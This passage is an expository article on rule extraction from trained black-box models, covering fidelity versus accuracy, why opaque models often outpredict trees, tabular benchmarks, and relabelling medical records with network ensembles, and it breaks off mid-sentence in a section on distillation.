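# Extracting rules from trained black-box models to check what they have learned

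## What rule extraction is and the two purposes it serves

Rule extraction produces readable rules that reproduce the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. The model is usually one that people cannot follow from input to output, such as a neural network. The rules might be a small decision tree or a page of if-then statements. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s. Some want to use the rules to make predictions, while others want to find out what the model has learned so that they can compare it with domain knowledge, meaning what doctors, lenders or biologists already hold to be true in their field. These two purposes call for different rules, though much of the early literature treated them as one.

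### Models that people can and cannot read

Nearly all these models are trained by supervised learning. A learning algorithm receives training examples, each with features (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results) and a label, which is the recorded answer (disease or no disease). The algorithm uses these examples to build a function that predicts labels for new cases. The task is called classification when the label is one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers set aside some labelled cases as a test set, because a model could score perfectly on its training examples just by memorising them.

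A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of questions. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a made-up example for heart disease. The first question is about the patient's resting electrocardiogram. Depending on the result, the next question may be about the patient's sex or whether their cholesterol is above 200. Every path ends in a leaf marked "disease" or "okay". A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first statement whose conditions hold decides the case. Small trees and short rule lists are transparent models because a person can work out the answer for a case by hand and see which features play no part in it. In a tree with ten thousand leaves, a person can still follow each step but can't understand the tree as a whole.

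A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and, roughly, switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In the networks of the early 1990s, the output usually rose gradually from 0 to 1 as the total increased. In many newer networks, it is zero up to the threshold and then grows with the total, without an upper limit. The input units hold the features, the output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the errors on the training examples. An ensemble combines many models, often by a vote or an average.

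Large networks and ensembles are opaque models, or black boxes. Anyone who has a network can print out every weight, but it is hard to tell from the weights what the network has learned. Craven explains that a typical network has hundreds or thousands of weights, that the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, and that a concept a specialist would recognise may be spread over many hidden units, each of which also contributes to other concepts.

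### From expert systems to extracted rules

Interest in extracting rules from networks came from people building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, usually with if-then rules taken from interviews with the specialist. Collecting and debugging those rules was widely considered the hardest and most expensive part. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) proposed training a network on examples instead ("connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network methods). Gallant's system, MACIE, stored the network as a table of whole numbers. When it had to justify a conclusion, it printed an if-then rule, which Gallant found amusing because the table contained no rules.

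A small example in the same paper shows where such rules can come from. The system chooses whichever of three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, has the highest weighted sum. There are three inputs, each worth +1 if true and −1 if false. Suppose the user has supplied only the second input, which is true. The sums are then 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. In Gallant's comparison, the two missing inputs can move G2 relative to G3 by at most 2, too little to close the gap of 7, so the system can rule out G2 without them. In effect the weights contain the rule "if the second input is true, then not G2", although nobody wrote it down. The system next asks for the third input and concludes G1 if it is true or G3 if it is false, without needing the first.

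*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to these connectionist expert systems, which reached a wider readership through a 1988 journal article. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also dates the first method to 1988. It identifies 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods, with many published in the 1990s, fewer afterwards and a revival in recent years.

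By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need classifying. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. They classified methods by the form and quality of the rules, the computation required, and whether the network needed special training beforehand. They also classified them by how much a method uses the network's internal structure, which is the criterion that later surveys mostly kept.

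### Reading the weights, or only the answers

Decompositional extraction reads the opaque model's internal weights or activations (the outputs of its units). It typically turns each unit into a rule and then combines the rules. Suppose a unit has three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Each input has a weight of 2, and the unit switches on when the total exceeds 3. One yes gives 2, two give 4 and three give 6, so the unit switches on exactly when at least two inputs are yes. The rule "2 of {A, B, C}" can therefore replace the weights without loss.

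That is an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. It is an ordinary "and" when M equals N and an ordinary "or" when M equals 1. For values in between, it replaces several "and" rules with one. The unit above would otherwise need three rules (A and B, A and C, B and C), and "5 of 10" would need 252.

Real units have uneven weights and many more inputs. An exhaustive search tries each input alone, then every pair, every triple and so on, keeps each set whose weights are sure to exceed the threshold, and removes redundant sets. But El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that a unit with *n* yes/no inputs has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such sets. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) avoided this problem by grouping similar weights and replacing each weight with its group's average.

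Towell and Shavlik's example is a unit with seven inputs. After grouping, three inputs have weight 6.1 and four have weight 1.1. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), gives the threshold as 10.9. One input of weight 6.1 plus all four of weight 1.1 comes to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two inputs of weight 6.1 come to 12.2, which is above it. The four smaller inputs therefore never change the outcome, so the method deletes them, leaving the rule "2 of 3".

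Towell and Shavlik tried the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Searching through subsets of inputs produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N method reduced a network of about 3,000 links to a rule set that fits in a table, though they called the rules "somewhat murky". These networks were favourable cases because they began as translations of textbook rules about DNA, so most of their units already stood for something a biologist could name. The method also assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between, and that a rule describing one hidden unit is no help if the unit has no meaning by itself.

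Pedagogical extraction uses only the opaque model's inputs and outputs. For the unit with three inputs, one could feed in all eight combinations of yes and no, see that four of them switch it on, and derive the rule "2 of 3" from the table. The model serves as an oracle that labels any input it is given. It can relabel the training data, replacing the recorded answers with its own predictions, or label synthetic (artificially generated) examples. Any algorithm that learns trees or rules can then train on those labels. Because the procedure doesn't need access to weights, it applies to ensembles and to models hosted on somebody else's server as well as to single networks.

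However, the complete table is almost never available. For example, the promoter data describe 57 positions, each holding one of four DNA letters, which makes about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> possible sequences. A pedagogical method generalises from a tiny sample of them. Some methods, termed "eclectic" in the 1995 survey, mix the two approaches.

Besides trees and rule lists, either approach can produce a scorecard, which awards points for each feature and adds them up, or an automaton, which moves between states as it reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The extracted rules are usually an approximation. Averaging the weights alters the network a little, and sampling its answers leaves some inputs untested, so anyone relying on the rules needs to measure how closely they match the network.

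### Fidelity and accuracy

Write N(*x*) for the network's answer on a case *x*, R(*x*) for the answer the extracted rules give, and h(*x*) for the true answer. Zhou defines two measures over a set of test cases:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(*x*) ≠ N(*x*)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(*x*) ≠ h(*x*)]

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the network agree, and accuracy is the share on which the rules are right. Both depend on where the cases come from. Rules with 95% fidelity on patients like those in a hospital's records could have much lower fidelity on kinds of patients the records do not contain, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution of cases it was measured on.

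Andrews and colleagues proposed a framework for judging extracted rules that included both fidelity and accuracy. It also included consistency (rules from separate training sessions should classify cases alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers usually measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a healthy patient is added to the test set and the network classifies the patient as ill. Rules that also give "ill" match the network but lose accuracy, while rules that give "healthy" gain accuracy but lose fidelity. The same conflict arises with every error the network makes, and Zhou called it the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

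Fidelity alone doesn't determine how accurate the rules are. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 90 of 100 test cases, and the rules have a fidelity of 95%, so they differ from the network on 5 cases. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right each time they differ. The rules' accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the network is right on all 5 of those cases, to 95%, if it is wrong on all 5.

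The accuracy of the rules can differ from that of the network by at most 1 minus the fidelity, so at 100% fidelity the two are equal. As Zhou observes, rules that are more accurate than the network must therefore become less accurate to reach perfect fidelity.

### Using networks, or for networks

The question arose from an extraction algorithm that Zhou and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, another gave high accuracy with moderate fidelity, and they left open which to prefer. In 2004 Zhou argued that the choice depends on what the rules are for, and that the field had been confusing two goals.

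Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce a model that is accurate and readable. The network is only a tool for producing the rules and can be discarded afterwards. Whether the rules agree with the network is then irrelevant, so Zhou would drop fidelity from the criteria and keep accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

Extracting a tree from a trained network can give a more accurate tree than learning one directly from the data. The network may capture the pattern better than a tree learner would, and a tree trained on its labels can gain some of that advantage. Extracted models are normally less accurate than the opaque model, but Löfström and Johansson report that in many studies they were still more accurate than transparent models built directly from the data. For this purpose, the extracted tree should be compared with a directly learned one, because if the two are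 equally accurate, there was no benefit in training the network.

Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to learn how the network behaves. The rules are therefore judged mainly by their fidelity to the network, and not by their accuracy. If the network is wrong about some group of patients, good rules make the same mistakes.

Zhou considered producing accurate, readable models the main goal of the field and understanding networks a secondary one. He argued that people use networks because they are sometimes more accurate, and that where they are not, another technique should replace them. This is reasonable for someone choosing a model from scratch, but less relevant to someone who isn't looking for a better predictor and has to decide whether to trust a network already in use.

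Verification, which means checking what a model has learned against domain knowledge, falls under extraction *for* networks. Craven lists it among the reasons for wanting comprehensible models, and mentions medical diagnosis as a field where users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it. A doctor who reads the rules for this purpose is looking for the network's mistakes, so the rules need to reproduce those mistakes and add none of their own.

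When the purpose is to check what the network has learned, rules that are more accurate than the network are a warning sign, although someone who wanted a predictor would welcome them. If the rules score higher on the same cases, they must correctly classify some cases that the network gets wrong. A doctor reading the rules will not find those mistakes.

Something similar happened in the DNA experiments. For the promoter problem, Towell and Shavlik compared the M-of-N rules with the network on the training examples. The rules matched the network's answer 98% of the time when it was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. Since a sequence either is a promoter or is not, any answer that differed from a wrong one was right, so the rules corrected about nine in ten of the network's errors. On splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts surplus stretches out of a gene's message, the figures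 were 95% and 31%. A network makes few errors on its own training examples, so the two low percentages rest on few cases. Still, the gap was large in both problems, and it also appeared with the rules from the subset search, which matched the network's wrong answers 38% and 24% of the time.

A likely cause is overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern. In the 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik found that their extracted rules did as well as their networks on unseen cases, or better, and suggested that extraction removes some of the overfitting. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules stayed about as good as before, which supports this explanation. Grouping weights and deleting the small ones would remove the kind of accidental detail that overfitting adds.

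A hospital could replace its network with extracted rules that leave out the network's quirks, and the quirks would no longer matter. But if the hospital keeps using the network to classify patients, a doctor who reads the rules and finds no problems will have approved a model that is better than the network.

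## Why opaque models often predict better than trees and rule lists

Opaque models often pick up patterns that a tree learner misses, partly because of the limited shapes of a tree's decision boundaries and partly because of how tree learners use their training examples. Some readable models that aren't trees avoid these problems, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether accuracy and readability conflict.

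### Diagonal boundaries

Each question in an ordinary decision tree is about a single feature. If two features are the axes of a graph, each question splits the graph along a line parallel to one axis, so the tree cuts the graph into rectangles and gives a single answer in each. Rule lists whose conditions each involve one feature have the same limitation.

Suppose *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, every point in the square is equally likely, and the true answer is "yes" whenever *x* + *y* is above 1. The boundary is then a diagonal line. A tree can approximate it by cutting the square into *k* vertical strips of equal width and choosing one cut-off for *y* in each. Across a strip the diagonal drops by 1/*k*, so the best cut-off is halfway down. The tree then gives the wrong answer in two small triangles per strip, one on each side of the cut-off. Each triangle has two perpendicular sides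 of length 1/(2*k*), so its area is 1/(8*k*<sup>2</sup>). Adding up all 2*k* triangles gives

error = 2*k* × 1/(8*k*<sup>2</sup>) = 1/(4*k*)

Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips, which gives the tree 50 leaves, and halving the error doubles the number of strips. A person can still classify any single case by answering about six questions, but is unlikely to look at 50 leaves and see that the rule is "add *x* and *y*". A tree with 10 leaves is easier to understand but gets 5% of cases wrong.

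A single unit of a neural network represents the boundary exactly, with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1. But a tree extracted from that unit would still need 25 strips to reach 99% fidelity.

More features make the problem worse. The network unit needs only one more weight to represent the rule that *x* + *y* + *z* must exceed 1.5, but the strips become square columns in a cube, and 1% error requires a grid of roughly 25 × 25 = 625 columns.

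Trees do better when the true boundary runs parallel to the axes. If the answer is "yes" only when *x* and *y* are both above 0.5, a tree with three leaves is exact, and no single linear unit can match it. The rule "*x* + *y* is above 1" is also readable, and a scorecard could express it. So the staircase is a weakness of trees and doesn't show that readable models in general must be less accurate.

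### Fewer examples after every split

A tree divides its training examples as it grows. If it starts with 1,000 patients and each question splits a group in half, about 31 patients remain in each group after five questions and about 8 after seven. The next question, and eventually the answer, must be based on only those patients. Suppose the true risk of disease in a leaf is 30%, so the right answer is "no disease". With 8 patients, there is about a 6% chance that most of them are ill and the leaf gives the wrong answer. A tree of that depth has 128 leaves, so several are likely to be wrong for this reason alone.

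A linear unit uses all 1,000 patients to set each of its weights. Networks with hidden layers have many more weights, but every patient can still influence all of them. An extracted tree suffers less from a shortage of examples than a directly trained one, because the black-box model can label as many synthetic examples as the tree needs.

### Unstable trees and averages

Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. Suppose that, among 200 patients, a first question about age classifies 150 correctly and a first question about blood pressure classifies 149. With a couple of different patients, the tree could start with blood pressure instead, and every question below it might change too. Two hospitals with similar patients could end up with trees that disagree about many cases, and whenever they disagree on a yes/no answer, one of them is wrong.

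Averaging reduces this kind of error. A random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, grows hundreds of trees. Each tree trains on a random resample of the examples and can choose from only a random selection of features at each split. Write *v* for the variance of one tree's prediction, meaning how much it would vary from one training set to another, and *ρ* for the correlation between the predictions of any two trees. The average of *B* trees has variance

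*ρv* + (1 − *ρ*)*v*/*B*

With a correlation of 0.3 and 100 trees, the variance is about 0.31*v, less than a third of a single tree's. Adding more trees can't bring it below 0.3*v, so the random selections are needed to make the trees differ from one another. Averaging also smooths the staircase, because the steps fall in different places in different trees.

Boosting instead adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. LightGBM and XGBoost are two widely used boosting programs. In both forests and boosted models, a person can read each tree but cannot follow how several hundred of them combine to make a prediction.

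### Features that the model builds for itself

If the data in the diagonal example had an extra column containing *x* + *y*, a tree could solve the problem with one question, but somebody would have to think of adding that column. A network's hidden units can learn sums like this on their own, and later layers can combine them into more complicated features.

Experts already knew which features to use for finding genes in DNA. Löfström and Johansson cite earlier work by Craven and Shavlik in which good accuracy was much harder to reach when the input consisted of single DNA letters than when it consisted of codons, the groups of three letters that a cell translates together. Once a biologist has recoded the data as codons, a learning algorithm no longer has to discover the grouping. Learned features therefore matter most where experts can't say which features to compute.

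### A lower bound for single trees

A theorem describes more precisely the accuracy lost by using a single tree. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) studied regression, where the label is a number, such as a blood-sugar level, instead of a class. They assumed that the data are additive, meaning that the label is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature plus random noise. Each contribution may follow a curve, and only *s* of the features have any effect.

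The tree predicts the average label of the training examples in each leaf. Tan and colleagues let it have the best possible set of leaves, even one chosen with full knowledge of the true curves, and they use separate examples to choose the splits and to compute the averages. Even then, with *n* training examples, the expected squared error can't shrink faster than

*n*<sup>−2/(*s*+2)</sup>

A rough version of the argument needs only two quantities. A leaf gives one number although the true value varies inside it. If leaves have width *w* along each relevant feature, this part of the error is proportional to *w*<sup>2</sup>. The other part comes from averaging a limited number of noisy labels. Tan and colleagues prove that it is at least *Lσ*<sup>2</sup>/(2*n*), where *L* is the number of leaves and *σ*<sup>2</sup> the variance of the noise. It takes about *w*<sup>−*s*</sup> leaves of width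 *w* to fill the space. Leaving out constants, the total error is therefore

*w*<sup>2</sup> + *w*<sup>−*s*</sup>/*n*

Narrow leaves make the first term small and the second large. The two are equal when *w*<sup>*s*+2</sup> = 1/*n*, and substituting that width gives the bound.

With 10 relevant features, the error falls as *n*<sup>−1/6</sup>, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. With 20 features, it takes 2,048 times as much. The error of the best methods designed for additive data falls roughly as *n*<sup>−2/3</sup> once *n* is large, so halving it takes a little under three times as much data, however many features are relevant.

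The bound arises because each leaf's prediction is based only on the training examples in that leaf. If smoking adds the same amount to a patient's risk at every age, a tree that has already split on age has to estimate the effect of smoking again in each age group. Tree programs usually choose each split greedily, taking the best one available without looking further ahead, but this doesn't explain the bound, which applies even to the best possible leaves.

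Tan and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered. CART, a standard tree program, improved at almost exactly the predicted rates when it used separate examples to choose the splits and compute the averages. The usual version, which uses the same examples for both, had larger errors and improved about as slowly. Random forests improved markedly faster, though still more slowly than the best methods for additive data.

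The theorem covers smooth, additive effects and squared error, so it doesn't show that trees do badly on every problem. With one relevant feature, a tree's error falls as *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>, the fastest rate any method can achieve. Also, the method that beats the tree in this comparison is an additive model, which people can read.

### How large the gap is in current benchmarks

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values read from those curves. For classification, a fixed formula then turns the sum into a probability. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version that builds each curve from many small trees and can include terms for selected pairs of features. Someone with a printout of the curves can work out a prediction by looking up each value and adding them up, as with a scorecard.

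Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as hospital or loan records. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training examples. Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, based on how often they beat one another. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%.

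The strongest models on the leaderboard are now tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of datasets, many of them artificial. For a new problem, the network takes in the labelled examples together with the cases to predict, and makes its predictions without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cheng, Gao and colleagues' *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings of 99 entries in a report dated 31 October 2026. Some of these ratings are below.

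| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gain from switching to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column shows the average percentage by which switching from each model to the best one for each dataset would reduce error. All the models except TabPFN-3.5 had their settings tuned, and each entry combines several versions with different settings. A combination of EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM, but a single tuned EBM still has a rating of 1,220, which is higher than that of the combined random forests.

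By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat the combined EBMs on about 71% of comparisons, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat them on about 97%. Judging by the last column, LightGBM's margin over EBM is fairly small. So a readable model was not far behind some of the best opaque ones until foundation models arrived, but it is much further behind now.

However, a high win rate can come from small differences. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, a TabPFN model scores 0.854 on average across 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost scores 0.828. Expressing differences as percentages of error can also exaggerate them. Prior Labs point to two TabArena datasets that the top models solve almost perfectly, where tiny differences between them look large.

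The leaderboard has no single decision tree, but Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) included one when they ranked six models on small regression datasets in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. On average error, TabPFN had a mean rank of 1.63, EBM 2.26, XGBoost 3.30, linear regression 4.33 and the single tree 4.78, the worst of the six. The EBM, a readable model, beat the well-known but opaque XGBoost, though Jia and colleagues had used TabPFN to choose four combinations of features to add to the EBM. Another additive model, given the same combinations, ranked only 4.65, so an additive form doesn't guarantee good results.

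Other comparisons also show that the type of readable model matters. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for tabular data. The study predates TabPFN-3.5 by two years, so it doesn't show how additive models compare with the current leaders.

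*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but included no opaque models. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. In classification, the methods had no stable ranking, and the best one depended on the dataset, so a single tree's poor performance in regression may not carry over to classification.

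Additive models also struggle with interactions between features. If two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together, no sum of one curve per drug can represent that properly, so the model needs a term for the pair. Effects that involve four or five features at once would need many more terms, which would soon make the model hard to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such combinations, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the datasets are small.

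### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, thinks researchers give up on them too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions (2018)*, she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticized a chart from DARPA, the US military research agency, that shows accuracy falling steadily as models become easier to explain. She described the chart as fictional and said such a smooth trade-off is unusual when the features are meaningful. She argued that many researchers don't attempt a readable model because they believe in this trade-off, and that those who do try get little help from common software. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, Rudin and her colleagues wrote that simple yet accurate models exist for many real-world datasets.

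In 2023, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues proposed an explanation for why easily read models can predict well, based on noise in the labels. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict every case. This noise makes complicated models more likely to overfit, and analysts who test their models on held-out data respond by choosing simpler kinds. Among these, the researchers argued, a larger share of the possible models do about as well as the best one, so there is a better chance that one of them is easy to read.

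Noise also narrows the gap by reducing how much a model's mistakes lower its accuracy. Suppose every patient has either a 30% or a 70% chance of falling ill. A perfect model always predicts the likelier outcome and is right 70% of the time. A simpler model that puts 5% of patients in the wrong group is right in 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68% of cases. Its mistakes lower its accuracy by two percentage points, whereas without noise they would lower it by five. In a test set of 500 patients, the two models would disagree about 25 of them, and the better model would be right on 17 or 18 of those, which is barely enough to tell the models apart.

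Tan and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion. Each extra leaf adds error in proportion to the variance of the noise, so noisier data favour smaller trees.

Rudin's claim is compatible with the benchmark results. She denies that a trade-off between accuracy and readability is *necessary*, and a readable model that matches the opaque ones on some dataset is enough to support her. The benchmarks show that the best opaque models predict better on average. Her advice is strongest where the features already mean something to an expert, the outcomes are noisy and the features' effects are mostly additive, as they may be in much medical and lending data. In those cases, comparing a neural network with a single decision tree trained on default settings will overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. An opaque model is more likely to be worth using when there is plenty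 of data, the labels are reliable and many features act in combination.

The choice between an opaque model and one that people can check also depends on how much a small difference in accuracy matters. A model that is two percentage points less accurate makes 2,000 more mistakes among 100,000 patients. A hospital might or might not accept that in return for a model its doctors can check.

No readable model competes in this way on images and text. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and none of them has a fixed meaning, since moving the object slightly changes which pixels show it. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into such systems without losing accuracy. Even so, a person could not work through these systems by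 hand. In text, a scorecard that counts words is easy to read, but it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

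## Medical records relabelled by an ensemble of networks

When an opaque model predicts better than rules learned from the same records, a rule learner can train on the model's answers instead. Zhou and Jiang (2003), in *Medical diagnosis with C4.5 rule preceded by artificial neural network ensemble*, applied this idea to patient data. They wanted rules that doctors could read and that kept much of the accuracy of an ensemble of neural networks. Their method, C4.5 Rule-PANE, builds on C4.5, Ross Quinlan's widely used decision-tree program, and on C4.5 Rule, a companion program that produces if-then rules. It has four steps:

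1. Train several networks, each on its own random resample of the patient records, and let them vote on each case. This combination of resampling and voting is called bagging.
2. Run every patient in the training data through the ensemble and replace the recorded diagnosis with the majority vote.
3. If more data would help, invent patients with random feature values and let the ensemble diagnose them too.
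4. Run C4.5 Rule on the new data.

If a patient's record gives the diagnosis as hepatitis but most of the networks classify the patient as healthy, the rule learner receives the record with the label "healthy".

Zhou and Jiang tried the method on diabetes, hepatitis and breast cancer, and reported that the rules predicted new cases well and were easy to read. *NeC4.5* (2004), also by Zhou and Jiang, describes a similar method that relabels the data in the same way but then grows a C4.5 tree. They claimed only that these trees "can be" more accurate on new cases than ordinary C4.5 trees.

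### How much accuracy the trees gained

Onaci, Vidrighin and colleagues built their own version and published its error rates in *Enhancing Classifiers through Neural Network Ensembles*. They used 11 networks, trained on 80% of the records, tested on the other 20%, and averaged results over 100 runs. The figures below are for C4.5 trees, so the procedure is closer to NeC4.5 than to C4.5 Rule-PANE. These runs used no invented patients, and the datasets did not include hepatitis.

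| Data | Records | Error of tree trained on recorded labels | Error of tree trained on ensemble's labels | Error of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 26.58% | 24.88% | 23.73% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.81% | 5.11% | 3.31% |
| Liver disorders | 345 | 39.38% | 36.70% | 35.25% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 47.35% | 45.56% | 42.02% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 8.85% | 7.20% | 0.66% |

Relabelling helped on all five datasets and also helped PART, a program that learns rules. On diabetes, relabelling closed about 60% of the gap between the tree and the ensemble, and on breast cancer 28%. These gains are small in absolute terms. The gain of 1.7 percentage points on diabetes amounts to fewer than three patients in a test set of about 154. Averaging over 100 runs removes much of the chance variation, but every run used the same 768 records, so the evidence is weaker than 100 separate groups of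 patients would provide.

The ensemble predicted the car data almost perfectly, so the labels must contain very little noise for relabelling to remove. When Onaci and colleagues weighted the networks' votes, the tree's improvement on cars almost vanished (8.85% to 8.77%). Adding random cases for the ensemble to label, however, cut the tree's error on cars by up to 70%, which suggests that the tree had been short of examples. Zhou and Jiang had found it best to add three times as many random cases as there were real ones, while Onaci and colleagues usually needed four or five times as many.

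The method also failed badly in one case. When Onaci and colleagues built the ensemble by boosting instead of bagging, the C4.5 tree's error on cars rose from 8.82% to 20.29%. They blamed the small number of networks, since boosting stopped after one or two that were already nearly perfect. But that ensemble was wrong on only 2.35% of test cases, so it should have changed few of the training labels. Their explanation doesn't account for why the tree's error rate was almost nine times the ensemble's.

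### Why the ensemble's labels can be better than the records

A leaf of a tree gives the majority label of its training examples. Take a leaf with five patients who are all healthy, and suppose each recorded label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The leaf gives the wrong answer if at least three of the labels are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.2<sup>3</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 5.8%

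If the ensemble's labels are wrong only 5% of the time, again independently, the same calculation gives 0.12%, which is 50 times lower.

An ensemble's labels can contain fewer errors than the records it was trained on, because one wrong label among hundreds of similar patients hardly affects it. Resampling also helps because a resample of the usual size leaves out about 37% of the records, so about four of the 11 networks are trained without a given patient's label. Onaci and colleagues also stopped training after about five passes through the data, as Zhou and Jiang had done, to keep the networks from overfitting. An ensemble that had memorised its training data would reproduce every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

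The noise in the records consists of wrong diagnoses and correct labels that the features can't predict, and relabelling with the ensemble changes both. In the diabetes experiment, the ensemble misclassified 24% of new patients. If its predictions differed from the records equally often for the 614 training patients, it would change about 146 labels. Presumably few of those were clerical errors, and most would belong to patients whose condition the eight features don't reveal. The new labels would be wrong for those patients, but they can still help the rule learner predict the more likely diagnosis for similar patients.

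### When the ensemble's errors cluster

The 0.12% figure assumes that the ensemble's errors are independent, which is unrealistic because networks tend to label similar patients the same way, and a leaf groups similar patients together. In the extreme case, the ensemble gives all five patients in the leaf the same label, so the leaf is wrong whenever the ensemble is. Its error rate is then 5%, hardly better than the 5.8% from the original records.

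Relabelling can do harm in larger leaves, because random errors increasingly cancel out as a leaf grows and shared errors don't. With 15 patients in the leaf, random errors in 20% of the records produce a wrong majority only 0.4% of the time, but the ensemble's shared errors still do so 5% of the time. A real ensemble's errors are only partly shared, so relabelling should help most where leaves are small and records are noisy.

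Relabelling is especially likely to erase evidence of rare conditions. Suppose six of 1,000 patients have an unusual combination of test results and all six are ill, while patients who resemble them in most other ways are healthy. If 20% of labels were wrong at random, the chance that six given healthy patients would all be recorded as ill is about 1 in 16,000, so the records contain good evidence of a real pattern. The networks may still vote "healthy" for all six, and no rule learner could then recover the pattern from the relabelled records.

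Erasing small groups of records would barely change the overall error rate and may even lower it, because rules that cover few examples have a much higher error rate than rules that cover many, as Weiss and Hirsh (2000) noted in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*. If an ensemble's relabelling removes ten accidental patterns and one real disease, the extracted rules could therefore be more accurate overall but miss the disease.

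### What relabelling does to Ripley's data

Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, illustrated relabelling with Ripley's data, an artificial dataset with two features and two heavily overlapping classes. They trained a support vector machine, an opaque model that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes and can draw it as a curve. The model classified 90% of the test points correctly. They then replaced each point's label with the class the model predicted, so all the points on the same side of the curve had the same label. They also added 1,500 artificial points labelled in the same way.

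The model was right on 90% of the test points, so relabelling gave the other 10% labels that differ from the class that generated them. The original labels had no such errors, because whoever generates artificial data knows which class each point came from. The original graph was untidy because the classes overlap. The relabelled graph is perfectly tidy, but Martens and colleagues were wrong to write that relabelling removes "all noise" from the data.

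Any model would produce an equally tidy graph. Even a useless model that labelled every point a red cross would clear the blue dots from among the crosses, because it would remove every blue dot. Relabelling makes the labels agree with the model, but they can still be wrong. Elsewhere in the chapter, Martens and colleagues describe the relabelled data more accurately as "free of apparent conflicts".

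The relabelled data can still be an improvement for someone who wants a good predictor. The best possible rule gives the more likely class at each point, and a model with a good boundary supplies that label nearly everywhere. But wherever the model's boundary is misplaced, every relabelled point between it and the ideal boundary gets the same wrong label. The 1,500 extra points make this worse by adding more examples of the same mistake.

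### Training on probabilities

Relabelling is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Researchers first used distillation to compress large models into smaller ones. The teacher often supplies probabilities, such as a 70% chance of disease, instead of a single answer. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains why using probabilities can help.

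Training usually means choosing the student that has the lowest average loss on the examples, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Ordinary training computes the loss from the recorded diagnosis alone. If the teacher puts the probability of illness at *p*, distillation uses

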